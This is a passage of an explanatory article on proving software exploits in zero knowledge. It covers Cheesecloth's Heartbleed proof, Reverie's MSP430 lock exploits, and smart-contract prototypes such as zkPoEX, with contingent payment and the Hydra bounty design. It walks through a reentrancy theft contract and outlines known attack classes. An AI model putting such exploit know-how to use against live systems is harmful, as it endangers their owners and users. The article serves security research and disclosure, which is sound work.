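In words, the data must definitely belong to someone, and the owner must not be the recipient. (The second condition also lets ⊥ data go to anyone.) If both conditions hold, the output is an exact copy of the secret, and the program made no decision along the way that depended on the secret. A different secret would therefore have produced a different output, which means the program does leak the secret.

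These rules miss many leaks. If a program adds zero to every byte of a password before sending it to the wrong person, the label changes to ⊤ and the circuit reports no leak. That limits which leaks a finder can prove, but it never makes a safe program look leaky.

The researchers used the labels to prove the existence of Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. A client can send an OpenSSL server a short text, called a heartbeat, and ask the server to send it back to show that the connection still works. The client also states the text's length, and the flawed versions of OpenSSL never checked that it matched the text. A client that sent 5 bytes and claimed to have sent 5,000 would also get back the next 4,995 bytes of the server's memory, which could include other users' passwords or the server's private keys.

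In the proof, a user logs in to a server and the program gives the password the label of that user's connection. The server then handles a secret request on another connection. If its reply contains the password, the labels don't match, which sets the vulnerability flag. The researchers had to change two OpenSSL functions, one that handles logins and one that writes to the network. The changes express a rule that any verifier can understand, that a password shouldn't be sent over another user's connection, without mentioning heartbeats. Using labels instead of checking two runs also made the circuit 30.6 per cent smaller.

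### Leaving out the public part of the run

Much of what OpenSSL does before the attack arrives is unrelated to it. Cheesecloth finds the longest opening stretch of the program that doesn't depend on secret input. The prover and the verifier each run that stretch on their own machines and take a snapshot of the registers and memory, and the proof starts from there. For OpenSSL, this cut the number of steps to prove from 25 million to 1.3 million. At the speed the researchers eventually achieved, proving all 25 million would have taken about 19 days instead of one.

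The method stops at the first operation that touches secret data, which caused a problem with FFmpeg. FFmpeg splits the secret GIF into packets, then sets up its decoder from public settings, and finally decodes the image. Cheesecloth would have stopped in the first phase and missed the public computation in the second, so the researchers had to divide the program into phases by hand, optimize each one and link the results together. A finder would need to know a program fairly well to do the same.

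Two further methods shrink the circuit. The first replaces some of the general step circuits, which include gates for every instruction, with smaller circuits that each contain only the instructions in one short stretch of code without branches. A routing network carries the processor's state from one stretch to the next and hides the order in which the program ran them. Cheesecloth has to estimate how many copies of each stretch to include, because counting them in the real run would reveal information, and it keeps some general step circuits in reserve in case the estimate is wrong. This made the GRIT circuit 41 per cent smaller, but saved only 10 per cent for FFmpeg and 6 per cent for OpenSSL, where the estimates were worse.

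The second method lets two neighbouring steps share one memory access, since programs seldom use memory at every step. If both need the access, the second waits. This saved 2 to 3 per cent.

### Measured times

Cuéllar and colleagues ran all three proofs on a machine with a 128-core Intel Xeon processor and 2 terabytes of memory, though the proofs needed much less memory. They used Diet Mac'n'Cheese, which they considered the fastest interactive proof protocol available.

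| Program | Steps | Multiplication gates | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 5,000 | 324 million | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg | 79,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL | 1.3 million | 160 billion | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

The text of the same paper gives figures for OpenSSL of about 37 hours and 460 GB, which are higher than those in its results table.

According to the tabulated results, all three proofs ran at about two million gates per second and exchanged 1.2 to 1.3 bytes per gate. Circuit size therefore predicts the time and data fairly well. The number of steps predicts them less reliably, because a step took about 65,000 gates in GRIT and about 123,000 in OpenSSL. These gates work on single bits, so comparing them with TinyRAM's roughly 1,200 gates per step makes little sense.

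Cheesecloth processed 15 to 31 steps per second, compared with about two for the TinyRAM proof of 2013. The older proof ran on fewer cores and a simpler processor, but it was only 780 bytes long. Cheesecloth's OpenSSL proof exchanged about 260 million times as much data.

Galois also published a separate series of times, without saying what hardware it used. By March 2024, the time for GRIT had fallen from 17 minutes (October 2020) to 1 minute 33 seconds, FFmpeg from 1 hour 47 minutes (April 2021) to 10 minutes 29 seconds, and OpenSSL from 2 days 23 hours (April 2022) to 7 hours 45 minutes. These times improved by a factor of 9 to 11, or one order of magnitude, though James Parker, one of Cheesecloth's developers, told Galois that the improvement amounted to "orders of magnitude".

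### Attacks with replies, and a run too long to check

A longer article on Cheesecloth, published in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security* in 2025, covers two more bugs. The blogger dybilar gives figures for both in a summary in *אם ירצה ה׳*. The summary needs some caution because dybilar misreads the 2023 gate count for OpenSSL by a factor of a thousand, but its times for the three older bugs match those Galois published for March 2024.

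One of the new bugs is in Secure Scuttlebutt, a protocol for exchanging messages between computers without a central server. The bug lets an attacker bypass the protocol's authentication. The GRIT exploit is a single file, but an attack on a protocol has to respond to what the victim sends back. Cheesecloth therefore runs two MicroRAM machines, one for the attacker and one for the victim, with a channel between them.

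The prover simulates both sides and so has access to the victim's secret key, which a fake attack could use to log in. Choosing the key by hashing the attacker's program wouldn't prevent this, because a program can reproduce its own text (a quine), hash it and work out the key. According to dybilar, Cheesecloth uses a hash-based commitment to rule this out. The proof covered 4.6 million steps, took 29 hours and required exchanging 306 GB of data.

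The other new bug lets an attacker paralyse a machine that uses OpenSSL by sending it a malicious certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity. OpenSSL calculates a square root modulo a number that the certificate supplies. The code expects that number to be prime, and can get stuck if it isn't. Shah's *Analyzing CVE-2022-0778* shows that this can push the processor to nearly full use.

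The usual claim is that something bad happens within T steps, but for this bug the finder has to show that the program is still running after an enormous number of steps. The run takes at least 10 trillion cycles. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, Parker says that checking them all would take tens or even hundreds of years. Even that seems optimistic, since the March 2024 proof of Heartbleed handled about 47 steps per second, and at that rate 10 trillion would take nearly 7,000 years.

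Cheesecloth analyzes the loop instead of running it. Suppose a simplified loop keeps squaring a number *t* modulo *n* until it gets 1. With *n* = 17 and *t* = 2, the values are 2, 4, 16 and 1, and the loop stops. With *n* = 15 and *t* = 6, the first square is 36, which is 6 modulo 15, so *t* is 6 again after every pass. A checker can confirm that a pass starting with *t* = 6 also ends with *t* = 6, then conclude by induction that the loop won't stop, without following 10 trillion passes.

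In a real program, other values, such as a counter, also change with each pass. Symbolic execution handles these by running the code on symbols instead of numbers. If the counter is *k* before a pass, it is *k* + 1 afterwards, whatever *k* is. The prover uses such facts to write a formal argument that the program reaches a state at least 10 trillion steps into the run. The zero-knowledge circuit then checks that each line of the argument follows from earlier ones, without revealing the certificate or the argument. This took 73 hours and 748 GB, according to dybilar, making it the most resource-intensive of the five proofs. But the resources needed depend on the length of the argument, not the length of the run.

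### From old bugs to a real disclosure

All the bugs in the 2023 paper were already public and had widely available fixes, as Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) note in *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix*. Using known bugs was the responsible choice for a test, but it meant that no vendor had to decide whether to believe a proof about an unknown one. It also made the preparation easier, because the researchers already knew that Heartbleed leaks passwords between connections when they decided which OpenSSL functions to label. Someone with a new leak would have to choose labels that fit the bug without revealing it.

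A vendor would also have to trust a lot of software. Each party builds its own circuit from the same program, so the verifier doesn't depend on the prover's copy. But an error in Cheesecloth's compiler could introduce a bug that the original program doesn't have. Cuéllar and colleagues count about 34,000 lines of their own code that users have to trust, as well as the Clang compiler and the C library, and acknowledge that reviewing all this is hard. They suggest formally verifying the tools.

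Criminals could use the same proofs to sell exploits. Cuéllar and colleagues reply that such a seller would find a buyer anyway. They offer no evidence for this, and it fits poorly with the case for Cheesecloth. If a proof helps an honest finder by removing the vendor's doubts, it should also help a criminal by removing the buyer's doubts.

Because Cheesecloth's proofs are interactive, they can't yet serve as the public warnings that Galois had in mind in 2020. The tool writes its circuits in standard formats, so a non-interactive proof system could in principle use them, but all the measured times are for a protocol that requires both parties to be online.

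Cuéllar and colleagues propose that a coordinator verify the proof when a vendor doesn't respond. Coordinators are trusted organisations that finders already use to confirm a bug and press the vendor to fix it. At present, the coordinator has to receive the exploit. With a live proof, it could confirm the bug without holding the exploit, though the vendor and the public would still have to trust the coordinator's confirmation.

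## Laboratory proofs from compiled binaries

Most people run a program as a binary, the file of processor instructions that a compiler produces from source code. The security company Trail of Bits, the other SIEVE team named in DARPA's announcement, worked on proofs about binaries with researchers from Johns Hopkins, Boston and Aarhus universities. In 2023 Green and colleagues reported proofs of exploits against unmodified programs for the MSP430, a small processor common in low-power devices.

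### Vulnerability or exploit

Green and colleagues object to source-level proofs because a flaw in the source may be harmless on a real processor. If `name` and `admin` in the door program were separate variables instead of neighbours in one struct, the C language wouldn't fix their positions in memory. The ninth character might open the door when the program is built with one compiler and land somewhere harmless when it is built with another. Heath and Kolesnikov's example was an access outside a buffer, which, according to Green and colleagues, many compilers prevent automatically.

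Other attacks work on a real processor but have no equivalent in a source-level system. BubbleRAM keeps the program and its data in separate memories, so it can't execute instructions that an attacker has injected as data. MicroRAM, the processor that Cuéllar and colleagues designed for Cheesecloth, has the same separation. A source-level proof also requires the source code, and much security-critical software is closed-source.

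Source-level proofs, however, cover much larger programs. Cheesecloth's OpenSSL proof covered a program of some 340,000 low-level instructions and followed a run about 26 times as long as the longest one that Green and colleagues proved. A vendor also probably shouldn't wait for an exploit before fixing a memory error. A write outside a buffer is a mistake on any processor, and Cuéllar and colleagues note that such errors in FFmpeg have let attackers execute code and share local files. The Heartbleed proof used the original attack as its witness, and a leaked password is harmful even if the attacker never controls the processor.

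The kind of proof a finder needs probably depends on the finder's goal. A memory error is enough to justify a patch, but bounty programs tend to pay for a demonstrated effect. Green and colleagues doubt that research teams would bother to disclose a simple out-of-bounds read in zero knowledge. Cuéllar and colleagues call the two projects largely complementary.

### A circuit for a real chip

The MSP430 toolchain follows the TinyRAM method, using an emulator to run the binary and record the execution trace. Unlike TinyRAM, the MSP430 was not designed to make its instructions easy to check. It has only 27 instructions, but 13 ways of specifying where an instruction finds its data. A single addition instruction can read two numbers from memory and write the sum back.

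The trace therefore has three extra entries for each step, two for reads and one for a write. The instruction is also stored in memory and can take up three words, which the processor has to read, so the circuit has to check six memory accesses per step.

Each step takes 10,691 AND gates. The processor model accounts for 7,247 of them, the product test for 2,280 and the other memory checks for 1,164. Arithmetic needs only 549.

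### Exploits as processor states

The predicate in these proofs checks the processor's state at each step of the run. In one useful test, the verifier picks an address, and the prover has to produce a valid run that ends with that address in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Someone who can send the program to any address can probably make it execute code of their choice. The verifier picks the address because the prover could otherwise choose one that the program reaches anyway.

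Another test looks for a forbidden system call. A system call is a program's request for a service, such as reading input or turning on a microphone. At each step, the circuit checks whether a call is in progress and whether it is the forbidden one. It then combines the results from all steps in one large OR, so the verifier learns that the forbidden call happened but not when.

Green and colleagues also suggest a test for attacks that give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. It would check whether the call GETEUID, which returns the current user's number, returns 0, the administrator's number. They left this for future work because their model has no users.

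The experiments used Microcorruption, a free online series of hacking exercises in which players attack a smart lock with an MSP430 inside. Every exercise ends with the system call UNLOCK, so the same predicate works for all of them. A proof that UNLOCK happened shows that the prover knows an input that opens the lock, but it doesn't distinguish a break-in from normal use by the owner. In the New Orleans exercise, for example, the programmers left the password in the binary, and an attacker who found it there could prove the same thing as an owner who already knew it.

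### System calls and a seed from the verifier

The MSP430 has no operating system, so the exercises come with a library that provides system calls, and Green and colleagues built the same calls into their processor model. When a program calls GETS to read input, the model freezes the registers and copies the prover's input into memory one byte per step. It stops at a zero byte or at the maximum length the program set, then unfreezes the registers. The model tracks its progress in a separate 48-bit value, because using the program's registers or memory could disturb the layout an exploit depends on.

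Randomness is harder to model. The RAND call returns only 16 bits, so trying all 65,536 memory arrangements is feasible. For a run of 51,000 cycles, that means emulating about 3.3 billion cycles, which is little work for an ordinary computer.

To prevent this, the verifier has to supply the randomness after the prover has committed to the input:

1. With a call named LOAD, the prover puts the whole input into a memory bank that becomes read-only once the program starts.
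2. The verifier sends a random seed. The circuit accepts a seed only once, and only after LOAD has finished.
3. The program starts at its normal first instruction. If it calls RAND at step *t*, it gets the first 16 bits of PRF(seed, *t*), where PRF is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed.

An exploit that works for only one arrangement now has one chance in 65,536 of working, and the verifier sees every failure. An exploit that works half the time would still pass half the time, so a verifier could ask for several runs with fresh seeds.

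A finder who posts a proof on a website can't offer this protection, because there is no live verifier to send the seed. The scheme also excludes attacks that make the program reveal an address and then use that address in the next input, because the whole input must be in place before the program starts. Cheesecloth's method for Secure Scuttlebutt, which runs the attacker's program inside the proof, would be one way to include these attacks.

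### Reverie

Few defences have so little randomness, and for the rest Green and colleagues wanted proofs that a finder could publish. They also point out that a finder may not want strangers connecting to the server that holds an unpatched exploit. Their prover, Reverie, therefore produces non-interactive proofs, using a method called "MPC in the head". In multi-party computation (MPC), several players compute a result together, although each holds only a meaningless fragment of the input. In Reverie, the prover's software simulates all the players.

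With 64 players, for example, the prover splits each secret bit into 64 random-looking bits whose sum is odd if the secret is 1 and even if it is 0. The players then evaluate the circuit gate by gate, with an imaginary dealer supplying the random values they need for AND gates. The prover does this many times and commits to what the dealer and the players did. A hash of the commitments then determines what the prover opens. In some runs the verifier inspects the dealer, and in the others it inspects all but one of the players.

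The fragments of 63 players don't reveal the secret, because the missing one could make the total odd or even. A cheat has to falsify at least one player's record, and goes undetected only if that record is the one that stays closed, a 1 in 64 chance. Green and colleagues aimed for 128-bit security, which means a cheat succeeds with a chance of about 1 in 2^128. That would take at least 22 runs with 64 players, and more because the dealer could cheat too.

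The product test needs large numbers, but the processor circuit works on single bits, so the dealer also helps convert bits to numbers. The dealer picks a random number *r* and gives the players fragments of it, both as bits and as a large number. The players add *r* to the secret number *x* bit by bit and reveal the sum, which gives no information about *x* because *r* is random. They then treat the sum as an ordinary number and subtract the fragments of *r*, which leaves them with fragments of *x* as a large number. The conversion takes three AND gates per bit.

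Reverie needs no trusted setup, and the verifier can check a proof while downloading it, without storing it. Green and colleagues compared it with other systems by proving 511 applications of a standard hash function, SHA-256. Reverie took 8 seconds and produced a 114 MB proof, while an older system, Ligero, took 400 seconds and produced a 1.5 MB proof. Much of the speed difference may come from hardware, since Reverie had 32 processor cores and Ligero used one.

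### Nine locks

The paper gives results for nine Microcorruption exercises, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Exercise | Weakness or attack | Cycles | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Password in the binary | 2,392 | 22 s | 7 s | 295 MB |
| Hanoi | Buffer overflow | 6,199 | 25 s | 18 s | 322 MB |
| Cusco | Buffer overflow | 5,178 | 21 s | 15 s | 269 MB |
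| Montevideo | Code injection | 6,676 | 28 s | 20 s | 358 MB |
| Johannesburg | Stack canary bypass | 6,311 | 26 s | 19 s | 332 MB |
| Santa Cruz | Code injection | 12,835 | 754 s | 39 s | 680 MB |
| Addis Ababa | Format string | 5,360 | 23 s | 17 s | 296 MB |
| Novosibirsk | Format string | 19,833 | 89 s | 63 s | 1,100 MB |
| Vladivostok | Address randomization bypass | 50,823 | 454 s | 152 s | 6,048 MB |

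A stack canary is a value that a program places in memory and checks later to detect overflows that overwrite it. A format string flaw makes the program treat an attacker's text as printing instructions, some of which can write to memory. In Addis Ababa, the attack overwrites the program's record of whether the password was correct.

Green and colleagues summarize their performance as 216 instructions per second and 119 KB per instruction. At those rates, Vladivostok's 51,000 cycles should take about four minutes and 6 GB. The proof was about that size but took more than seven and a half minutes. Most of the other exercises did better than the summary figures, with six running at 223 to 248 cycles per second and needing 52 to 55 KB per cycle.

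Santa Cruz took longer to prove than Vladivostok despite needing a quarter of the cycles, and the paper doesn't explain why. The 7 in its proving time of 754 seconds may be a misprint, since 54 seconds would fit the pattern of the others and its checking time and proof size are normal.

Green and colleagues also don't say whether a verifier supplied the random seed for the Vladivostok proof. If no verifier did, the proof shows only that the exploit works for at least one arrangement of memory.

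The times in the table exclude some of the preparation. Assembling the circuit for a run of 7,000 steps took six minutes and 20 GB of memory, while proofs for runs of about that length took less than half a minute. The circuit depends on the length of the run, so a prover could presumably reuse it for other exploits with runs of the same length.

Reverie usually processed several times as many steps per second as Cheesecloth, on a machine with a quarter as many processor cores. The comparison is rough because the two systems model different processors.

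### Attacks outside the model

The circuit describes what each instruction should do according to the chip's specification, but some attacks rely on behaviour that isn't in any specification. Spectre and Meltdown exploit side effects of fast processors working ahead of the program. Rowhammer accesses the same part of a memory chip so often that nearby bits flip. In Green and colleagues' model, memory changes only when the program writes to it, so a Rowhammer attack would look like an invalid run. They didn't consider this a major limitation, because they knew of no documented use of such attacks outside laboratories.

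They are more worried about badly chosen predicates, which can make a valid proof "semantically meaningless". Microcorruption avoids the problem by specifying UNLOCK in advance, but a complex system may have too many dangerous states for a bounty programme to list.

Green and colleagues also write that their proofs "cannot be manipulated or forged" and guarantee that an exploit will work on hardware. Both claims assume that the circuit and the software around it are correct, and Wen and colleagues describe building circuits by hand as error-prone. Trail of Bits later forged a proof by exploiting bugs in Google's prover code, as it reported in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026).

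### x86, ARM and operating systems

The MSP430 was meant as a first step. In *Reinventing Vulnerability Disclosure using Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2020), Trail of Bits promised that by the end of its four-year project users would be able to prove statements about programs for x86, the processor family in most PCs. It estimated that an x86 step might take 100,000 gates, in which case proving an exploit of 10,000 instructions would take 48 GB. Reverie later needed 5 to 11 bytes per gate, which would reduce the figure for the same exploit to about 5 to 11 GB.

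The company planned to shrink the circuit by leaving out unused instructions. x86 has about 3,000 instructions, and most programs use a few hundred. Trail of Bits' *Circuitous* generates a circuit for a particular binary in this way, though it supports only a subset of x86. The approach works poorly for some exploits because injected code may use instructions that the original program never does, and adding them to the circuit would give the verifier a hint about the attack.

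A related tool, *shol'va*, records runs of x86 Linux programs and turns them into circuits and inputs for a proof. Neither project's documentation includes a proved exploit or a proving time. There seems to be no published proof of an exploit on x86 or on ARM, the processor family in most phones.

Proofs involving full operating systems are further off. *ZeroOS* (2025) lets developers of zkVM programs include only the parts of Linux's interface that a program needs, which limits the code they have to trust. But an exploit may depend on the omitted parts. For example, a proof of an attack on the boundary between users and the system has to model that boundary.

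The Cartesi Machine, a simulated RISC-V computer, comes closer. It boots Linux and has separate privilege levels and memory protection, according to Cartesi's *System architecture*. The proposal *Cartesi Machine execution provable using ZK using RiscZero* describes how the developers started trying to prove the machine's runs inside a zkVM, then paused the work.

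## Prototypes for smart contracts and bug bounties

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger with identical copies on many computers. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, without approval from a bank or anyone else.

Mistakes in smart contracts are expensive. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) lists nine failures on Ethereum, the blockchain that most of this work concerns, and three of them affected at least $150 million each. Smart contracts are also much easier to write proofs about than x86 programs or operating systems.

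Anyone can download a contract's code and its stored data, so the finder and the vendor don't have to agree on which version of the target to use. Contracts run on the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), a simple processor implemented in software. Every computer on the network has to get the same result from the same transactions, as Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh explain. An exploit that works from a given state therefore always works from that state, and a prover gains nothing by grinding.

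The predicate is also easier to define, because the harm can often be measured as a number. "The contract's balance falls from 3 to 0" is precise, matters to the owner and, unlike a hand-placed assertion, doesn't reveal which line is faulty.

### A theft in one transaction

This contract works as a small bank for ether, Ethereum's currency:

```solidity
contract Bank {
    mapping(address => uint) owed;
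    function deposit() public payable {
        owed[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }
    function withdraw() public {
        uint amount = owed[msg.sender];
        msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
        owed[msg.sender] = 0;
    }
}
```

The bank pays the customer on line 8 before recording, on line 9, that it owes nothing. The customer can be another contract, and sending ether to a contract runs that contract's code. An attacker can therefore write a contract that calls `withdraw` again each time it is paid, before line 9 has run. This flaw is called reentrancy, and it caused the $150 million failure of a fund called The DAO.

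Suppose the bank holds 3 ether of other people's money and the attacker starts with 1:

| Event | Ether in the bank | Recorded debt to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transaction | 3 | 0 |
| Deposit | 4 | 1 |
| First withdrawal | 3 | 1 |
| Second withdrawal | 2 | 1 |
| Third withdrawal | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth withdrawal | 0 | 1 |
| After the transaction | 0 | 0 |

The attacker ends up with 4 ether. All of this happens in a single transaction. The finder must prove the first and last rows of the middle column while hiding everything that produced them.

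A 2023 prototype called zkPoEX let a finder prove possession of a simple reentrancy exploit in zero knowledge, and it won the decentralized-finance track of the ETHDenver hackathon. According to RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security*, it runs an EVM written in Rust inside the company's zkVM. The finder's private inputs are the attacking contract's code and the message that triggers it. The public input is the state of the blockchain, including every account the transaction involves. The program inside the zkVM executes the transaction, checks that it succeeded, and checks that the caller, the attacking contract and the target have three different addresses. It then outputs the drop in the target's balance, a hash of the public state and a hash of the private inputs. A vendor who later receives the exploit can use the hash of the private inputs to confirm that it is the one from the proof.

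The proof took about 4 minutes and 16 GB of memory on an Apple laptop chip. To achieve this, the developers had to reduce the number of times the two contracts called each other. In the example above, that would mean draining a bank that holds 3 ether instead of 300.

### What the verifier has to check

The developers have since rebuilt the tool. zkoranges' *zkPoEX*, the project's documentation as of February 2026, describes proofs tied to a real Ethereum block. Each block contains a state root, a hash that fixes the balance, code and stored data of every account. The program inside the zkVM checks the target's data against this root, so a finder can't secretly add a bug to the target's code. The program then places the attacking contract at an unused address and calls it once.

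The finder states the harm as a list of assertions, such as a change in an account's balance or a transfer of tokens, and the check succeeds only if the verifier supplies the same list. One assertion, `no-deals`, rules out deals, which give an account extra money at the start of the simulation. Deals are convenient for testing, but an attack that needs more starting capital than anyone could raise poses little threat.

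The verifier must still check that the state root in the proof belongs to the real Ethereum chain, because the proof doesn't show this. A verifier who doesn't look it up might accept an attack on a bank that doesn't exist on that chain. The verifier also has to decide whether the balance change is a theft. A contract designed to give 3 ether to the first person who asks would satisfy the same assertion as the robbed bank, and zkoranges warns that a successful run doesn't establish that anything unauthorized happened.

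### Proof of Exploit and 0xHacked

A second prototype, Proof of Exploit, uses a zkEVM, a set of circuits that represent the EVM directly instead of running it as a program inside a general zkVM. The finder copies the blockchain at a chosen block, locally adds a block containing the hidden transaction, and uses that block as the witness. The predicate is a contract called Challenge, and the transaction must change its stored value `isSolved` from false to true. Challenge's code is public, but the attacking contract stays hidden.

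This is more flexible than a list of balance changes, because Challenge can test anything a contract can compute. But the verifier has to read Challenge carefully, because the proof-of-exploit template has a placeholder for arbitrary code and then sets `isSolved` to true. If the placeholder were left empty, Challenge would accept any call. Proving takes more than 200 GB of memory, at least 12 times what the first zkPoEX demonstration needed, though the two didn't prove the same transaction. The published example comes from Sepolia, a test network whose currency is worthless.

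0xHacked tried to turn the idea into a service. According to CriptoNoticias, the platform takes a snapshot of Ethereum at a particular block, and the hacker runs a hidden contract against the snapshot in a zkVM based on RISC Zero's. The proof comes with a list of state changes, which the platform uses to calculate how many tokens moved. 0xHacked later renamed itself SecurFi. A catalogue entry for SecurFi's *zkProver* (2023) lists June 2024 as the date of the last change to the proving software.

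There seems to be no documented case of a bounty paid on such a proof. RISC Zero did pay a $50,000 bounty for a bug in the proving software itself, which Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis reported in *Arguzz* (2025). The prototypes show that the proofs are feasible for simple attacks, but not that a contract's owner would pay after seeing a proof.

### Paying for something that is still hidden

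An owner who has checked a proof still needs the exploit to fix the bug. The owner must exchange payment for it with the researcher, and neither wants to go first.

The usual solution is escrow. The owner gives the reward to an agent whom both sides trust, and the finder gives the agent the exploit. If the exploit's hash matches the one in the proof, the agent gives the exploit to the owner and the reward to the finder. The agent doesn't need to understand the exploit, but could still steal it. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, has a more limited arrangement. According to Immunefi's *Attackathon*, a project can deposit its reward money in a public vault, which shows finders that the money exists but doesn't settle who decides whether a report deserves it.

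Zero-knowledge contingent payment removes the agent. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed it in 2011, and someone first carried it out on the Bitcoin network in 2016, once general-purpose proofs had become practical. Bitcoin Wiki's *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payment* names the sale of exploits to software developers as one possible use. It works like this:

1. The finder encrypts the exploit *s* with a random key *k*, giving *c* = Enc_k(*s*), and computes the hash *y* = SHA256(*k*).
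2. The finder sends the owner *c* and *y*, with a zero-knowledge proof that the key behind *y* decrypts *c* to a working exploit.
3. The owner checks the proof and posts a payment that the finder can collect only by signing for it and publishing a key whose hash is *y*.
4. The finder publishes *k* and collects the money. The owner uses *k* to decrypt *c*.

Without the signature, anyone who saw *k* on the network could try to use it to collect the payment first. Strangers can still see *k*, but it is useless to them without *c*, which only the owner received. If the finder never publishes *k*, a refund transaction signed in advance by both sides returns the money after a deadline.

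The proof now has to cover the hash and the encryption as well as the attack. The hash adds little to the circuit. *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited* (Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues) describes a SHA-256 circuit with 22,272 AND gates, about as many as two steps of the MSP430 circuit from the previous section.

The same paper describes an attack on the protocol as people had implemented it. The proofs needed a trusted setup, which the buyer ran because the proof only had to convince the buyer. This prevents the seller from forging a proof, but a dishonest buyer can choose parameters that make the proof leak part of the secret. Campanelli and colleagues wrote a malicious buyer for a program that sells Sudoku solutions and used it to learn the value of a cell without paying.

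*Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017), from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that the original idea survives the attack. The buyer and seller can generate the parameters together, or the seller can test the buyer's parameters before using them. Thorough tests take a lot of computation. Lighter ones guarantee only witness indistinguishability (WI), meaning the buyer can't tell which of several valid secrets the seller used. This doesn't protect the solution to a Sudoku, which has only one, and it may do little to protect an exploit, since many different working inputs may all depend on the same faulty line. *WI Is Not Enough* is a later paper on these repairs. A finder who uses a zkVM today can probably avoid the attack, because any setup parameters can come from a public ceremony instead of from the buyer.

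Another problem with bug bounties, which no change to the setup can fix, is that the news that a bug exists can be valuable by itself. Campanelli and colleagues imagine a company that learns from the proof that its new product has a bug, postpones the launch and never buys the exploit. They propose that the finder prove a weaker claim before payment, namely that if the finder has a working exploit, the finder knows a secret whose hash is *y*, and otherwise almost certainly doesn't know one. This claim is true whether or not the finder has an exploit, so the company learns nothing about the product from it. The company then offers a payment locked to *y*, which only a finder with an exploit can collect. This payment is for the news that the bug exists, and buying the exploit itself takes a further step.

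### Adding a deadline

Some owners might prefer to pay the finder to stay silent and put off the repair. *zkTripster*, by tripster-hackers, therefore combines a proof with time-lock encryption, which guarantees that anyone can decrypt the exploit after a set time. The owner can pay to get it sooner. *Orchid Mantis*, released in May 2026 by a developer using the name "unprovable", also uses a time lock. Its first version is labeled experimental.

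A time lock pressures the owner, but the finder can't cancel it if a good-faith repair takes longer than expected. This is especially dangerous on Ethereum, where nobody can edit a contract's code after deployment, so a repair may require moving everyone's money elsewhere first.

### Hydra, a bounty without a proof

Breidenbach and colleagues avoid the need for a proof by building the bounty into the contract. In their design, Hydra, several programmers independently write the same contract, ideally in different languages. A main contract holds the money and sends every request to all the versions, called heads. If the heads' outputs match, the request goes through. If the outputs differ, at least one head must have a bug, so the main contract cancels the request, pays a bounty to whoever sent it and switches to an emergency mode for returning the funds.

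The finder has to reveal the input to claim the money, but this does little harm because an input that breaks one head doesn't break the whole contract. Payment is automatic, and nobody has to judge the report.

An attacker who finds a bug in one head could keep quiet and look for an input that fools all of them in the same way. The risk is that somebody else claims the bounty in the meantime. Breidenbach and colleagues calculate that claiming is the better choice if

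> bounty > balance / (α · gap + 1)

Here α is how fast honest finders work compared with the attacker, and the gap is how many times more likely an input is to break at least one head than all of them. In a NASA experiment with conventional software, three versions had an average gap of 4,400. With that gap and α = 1, a bounty of about $230 would protect a contract holding $1 million. The bounty needed depends heavily on the programmers making different mistakes. With a gap of 75, it would be about $13,000.

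On a public blockchain, other people can see a claim before it takes effect and pay a higher fee to get their own claim in first. An attacker could therefore keep a bug secret at no risk and jump ahead of any honest finder. To prevent this, Hydra requires finders to first make a deposit that looks like an ordinary payment to an unknown address, and to reveal its purpose later. For a $100,000 bounty running for a week, a deposit of $278 makes simple queue-jumping unprofitable.

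Zero-knowledge bounties need this kind of protection too. A thief can't extract the exploit from a published proof, but could copy the proof and submit it to an automatic bounty as their own. Including the finder's payment address in the statement being proved would prevent that.

Breidenbach and colleagues put a Hydra token contract on Ethereum with a $3,000 bounty. They estimate that the design suits 76 per cent of the contracts in use. However, somebody has to write several versions of the contract, called heads, before launch, whereas someone who finds a bug can make a zero-knowledge proof about any existing contract. Hydra also misses any bug that all the heads share. Of the nine failures in the paper, Hydra would have dealt only partly with the two largest, both in the Parity wallet, which account for about three-quarters of the money.

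### One block, one transaction

A zkPoEX proof covers a single block, and Ethereum adds several blocks a minute. By the time the owner reads the proof, the money may have moved or another transaction may have fixed the vulnerability. The proof also can't show that the attack will still work next week, which matters to an owner deciding whether to shut down a service immediately. A dishonest finder could choose an old block and prove a bug that the owner has already dealt with, so the owner should insist on a recent block.

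zkPoEX covers one transaction at a time. It can represent an attack that distorts a price and profits from it within the same transaction, but not one that waits for the market to move, needs several blocks, or depends on getting ahead of another trader. In the last case, even a perfect simulation would leave out the competitors who might copy the attack and collect the money first. The tool also rejects any exploit that reads the hashes of earlier blocks, because the state root doesn't vouch for them.

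Contingent payment would also suit criminals who sell exploits, because it requires no trust and little identification. A seller can deliver the same exploit to the owner and to a thief, since the proof can't rule out other copies. The thief may well pay more. Breidenbach and colleagues cite estimates that serious exploits fetch as much as 10 to 100 times the bounty on grey markets, and compare Apple's maximum bounty of $200,000 in 2018 with the $1.5 million that the broker Zerodium reportedly offered for some iPhone attacks.

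For smart contracts, though, a criminal with a working exploit has less reason to look for a buyer, because the exploit can take the money directly. Extortion seems the likelier abuse, because a proof that someone can empty a contract makes a threat convincing. zkPoEX's licence forbids using it for extortion or ransom, but this is unlikely to deter criminals. There seems to be no documented case of a criminal using such a proof to sell an exploit or extort money.

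## The first live use: Google's withheld quantum attack

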